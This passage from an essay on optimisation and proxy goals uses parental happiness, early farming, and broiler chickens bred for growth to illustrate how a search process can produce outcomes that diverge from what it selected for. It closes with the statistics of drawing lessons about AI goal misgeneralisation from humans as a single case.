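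How happy parents are compared with other adults depends heavily on where they live. Jennifer Glass, Robin Simon and Matthew Andersson (2016) compared 22 rich countries and found that parents were at the greatest disadvantage in the United States. The gap was smaller in countries with more paid leave and cheaper childcare. Parents may therefore be unhappy because they are short of money and time rather than because they have children.

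Different measures of well-being can also favour different choices. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found in 2014 that American adults with children at home rated their lives about as highly as similar adults without them, but felt more joy and more stress from day to day. An optimiser would discourage people from having children if it only minimised stress, but encourage them to if it only maximised joy.

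### Early farming

Farming, a much older change people made to their environment, may have made average lives worse while greatly increasing the number of people. World population grew from perhaps 5 million when farming began to about 250 million two thousand years ago.

Skeletons provide most of the evidence about health. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 1984 collection edited by Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos, compared foragers and farmers in many parts of the world. In most of these places, farmers had more signs of infection and poor nutrition. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) later combined skeletal measurements with ancient DNA from 167 Europeans to compare each person's height with the height expected from their genes. Relative to that expected height, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them.

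Skeletons can be misleading evidence of health, however. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that disease takes time to mark the bones, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years, while someone with clean bones may have died quickly. The height result is less affected by this problem, but the sample is fairly small, and height is only a rough guide to health, let alone happiness.

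Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and begun to farm. Women in settled camps had more disease and lost more of their children, but they had so many more births that they still raised more children. If early farmers were similar, farming could have spread because it increased reproduction, even if it made most people's lives harder.

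The change to farming may have been good on some views of welfare. Suppose 5 million foragers each had a welfare of 10, and 250 million farmers each had a welfare of 5. Average welfare would halve, but total welfare would rise from 50 million to 1,250 million. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare could regret how early farmers lived and still be glad that people took up farming. But this depends on the farmers' lives having been worth living, which we can't determine from their skeletons.

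### Farmed chickens

Farm animals are a more extreme case. According to *The Selfish Machine*, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Chickens outnumber people. Carys Bennett and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 23 billion chickens were alive at any time, far more than any other bird species.

The red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, has one of the most successful lineages in history if success is measured by the number of gene copies or individuals. Farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them for meat at around six weeks old. The success looks smaller when measured in life-years, because 70 billion lives of six weeks add up to only about 8 billion years.

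Breeders have mainly selected meat chickens for fast, cheap growth. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised birds from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 breeding line on the same feed. After eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kg on average and the 2005 birds weighed 4.2 kg.

This growth is hard on their legs. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 chickens in Britain shortly before slaughter and found that 28% walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk. Lameness seems to hurt them. When T. C. Danbury and colleagues let chickens choose between feed with and without a painkiller, lame birds ate more of the feed with the painkiller than healthy birds did.

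We can't tell from this whether the average chicken's life is worse than no life, because we don't know how to find the neutral point on a chicken's scale of happiness, and conditions vary between farms. But a population objective would count the growth in numbers as a great success however good or bad those lives are. If they are bad on balance, every extra billion chickens makes the world worse on the total view.

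Nobody designed farming to increase the number of farmers, but breeders deliberately optimised chickens for growth. They could see the lameness, and some have since added leg health to their breeding goals. This difference matters for AI because it shows that people who supervise an optimiser can correct a proxy. However, they need a reason to do so, and the chickens have no part in that decision.

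### Learning from one species

Human history shows that a search process can produce capable agents whose goals differ from what the search selected for, but this one case can't establish how often that happens. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then count humans as one failure, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 16% and 99%. If we count them as one success instead, the range is 1% to 84%. These ranges are so wide that we would learn little about the next optimiser even if we settled the argument between Soares and Cannell.

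The calculation also generously assumes that humans are a random example of the kind of process we care about. The blogger tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which make up far more of life than humans do. A commenter reasonably asked why that matters, since bacteria and trees don't make plans. Humans are the relevant case if the question is what happens to minds that can plan, but they are still only one case.

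Studying eight billion people separately doesn't solve this problem, because they share nearly all their genes and much of their recent history. It can still show how the proxies work. In the Swedish records, parents gained status but had fewer descendants, and among the Agta, births rose while health got worse. To find out how often such conflicts occur in machines, researchers would have to train many systems under different conditions and then change the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did with their games.
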